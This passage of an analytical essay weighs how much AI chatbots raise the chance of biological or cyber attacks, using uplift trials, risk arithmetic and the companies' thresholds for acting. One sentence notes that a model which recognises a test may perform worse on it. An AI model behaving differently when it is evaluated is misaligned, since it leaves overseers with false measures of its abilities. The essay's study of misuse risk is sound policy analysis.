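Suppose a crime has two steps, and a chatbot raises the chance of passing the first from 40% to 80%. If the chance of passing the second is 50%, overall success rises from 20% to 40%. If it is 1%, overall success rises from 0.4% to 0.8%. The success rate doubles in both cases, but in the second case 1,000 attempts would produce only four more successes. A hard later step therefore keeps the extra harm small only if each success does limited damage.

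### Old trials and extreme harm

The other side answers that trials lag behind the models, and that even a small increase matters when an attack could kill millions. They are right about the lag. Active Site tested models from mid-2025, and OpenAI's models improved on a virology troubleshooting test from about 41% in August 2025 to about 52% in April 2026, according to scores that Anterola and colleagues collected.

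A model that scores better on tests doesn't always help people more. Anterola and colleagues report that the uplift in Anthropic's trials with experts rose from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so both changes could be due to chance. A model that recognises a test may also perform worse on it.

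Not every new model brings a large jump, either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's newest flagship as highly capable in biology, but with mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct step up. The comparison covers only SecureBio's own tests, which had no human volunteers. So the lag alone doesn't show how much help novices get today.

The argument about extreme harm is mainly arithmetic. If Righetti's figure of 2,000 expected deaths per year rose by a factor of 1.42, there would be about 840 more deaths per year, which would justify considerable spending on safeguards. At the lower limit of the trial's interval, 0.74, there would be about 520 fewer. The calculation also applies a ratio from laboratory tasks to a whole attack, so it shows only that a modest uplift could be important.

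The same reasoning could justify restricting textbooks, laboratory videos and university courses, all of which must help a few dangerous people. Societies accept those risks because the benefits are large. Anyone deciding fairly whether to restrict chatbots would also count their benefits, including those to biologists whose questions the safeguards block, and estimate how much risk each restriction removes.

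Estimates for biology are also very hard to check. Anterola and colleagues note that successful sophisticated attacks are so rare that researchers can't compare a model's predictions with real outcomes. Researchers can ask experts for better guesses, but they have no record of attacks to check those guesses against.

Unlike terrorist plots, hacking and fraud are attempted often, so a large change in success rates should eventually appear in surveys of victims. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds a rapid rise in reported incidents of AI misuse and crime, with strong evidence for cyberattacks and fraud. But much of its data comes from media reports, and a rise in incidents involving AI doesn't necessarily mean more crime in total, as with the terrorist plots.

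Defenders use AI too. Anterola and colleagues estimate, in an illustrative calculation, that AI adds about $68 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime, before counting any use of AI in defence. About 73% of that figure comes from common attacks such as phishing and simple malware, where they think defenders' AI is most mature. If defence cancelled three quarters of the harm from those attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion. Many of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, so the example shows how much defence could matter but doesn't measure the cost of AI crime.

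### Do people with some training gain first?

A third view is that trials with novices test the wrong people. Someone who already knows some biology can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so trained people should benefit from a new model before beginners do. If companies wait to act until novices succeed in a laboratory, people with partial training may already have had dangerous help for some time.

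*The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes a related criticism from Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, a co-author of the 2020 chain model. They argue that researchers focus too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leave states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Past cases give this some support. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a government scientist who worked on biodefence, and the Boko Haram members who used chatbots belonged to an experienced organisation.

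Trial results point the same way, though less clearly. PhD biologists and professional penetration testers both did significantly better with AI, but RAND's hacking trial weakly suggested that novices gained more than technical people. Even if beginners improve more, trained people may reach a dangerous level of ability first because they start much closer to it.

The objection is that there are few experts. In Righetti's model, there are about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. Each capable biologist is about ten times as likely to try as a capable graduate. These inputs imply that, before excluding anyone the authorities stop, biologists make up about half of the capable people who would try today. After the 10-point rise among graduates, they would make up only about a tenth.

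Both experts and novices are therefore worth testing. Trials with experts can give an earlier warning, and trials with novices show whether the number of potential attackers is about to grow. Anterola and colleagues find that many evaluations concentrate on novices, which makes it hard to tell how close models are to the higher danger levels that companies define in terms of experts.

### How much novice uplift requires action?

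In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues say that including a risk doesn't necessarily mean it "requires policy action". Their report informs governments but does not set a level of novice uplift at which anyone has to act. The companies define such levels themselves. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording in July 2026:

| Company | Who receives the help | Level that triggers action |
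|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help with known threats, beyond the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | The model can "significantly help" them make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |

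OpenAI requires strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at the High level. It is concerned that such a model could significantly increase the likelihood and frequency of biological or chemical terrorism. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

None of the three definitions gives a number for uplift. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, OpenAI's wording could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If Righetti's 20 million graduates are the novices, 0.01% is 2,000 people. At Righetti's current rate of about three attempts a year per 100 million capable graduates, 2,000 people would make about one attempt every 17,000 years. All 20 million would make about one attempt every 20 months.

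Anthropic has also found its own threshold hard to apply. Its April 2026 policy asks for a compelling argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but does not list in advance the tests that would show a model has passed. This lets the company use new kinds of evidence, but makes it harder for outsiders to check the decision.

OpenAI and Anthropic have acted before proving uplift. In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the High level and warned of "novice uplift" (Fortune, 2025). It later treated GPT-5 as High while saying that it lacked definitive evidence, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. The companies may have decided differently because their models, definitions or levels of caution differ.

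OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that November, the company still tested biological abilities against the High level and the more serious Critical level. It rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

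State laws in California and New York instead define catastrophic risk by the harm, partly as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. To apply that definition to a trial result, a company would still have to estimate every other step that leads to the harm.

Anterola and colleagues tried to write a common numerical threshold for biology and concluded that nobody can do so yet. Setting one would require a test that covers the whole chain of steps in an attack, is accepted by more than one company, and still leaves models room to improve their scores. They suggest a future trigger such as a doubling in the chance of completing an attack, provided that the improvement comes from help with the practical steps that now stop people, not from better answers to questions that chatbots already handle well.

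OpenAI's thresholds for hacking don't mention novices. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A company can test for that ability without recruiting volunteers, but the result doesn't show how many unskilled people would use such a model to commit a crime.
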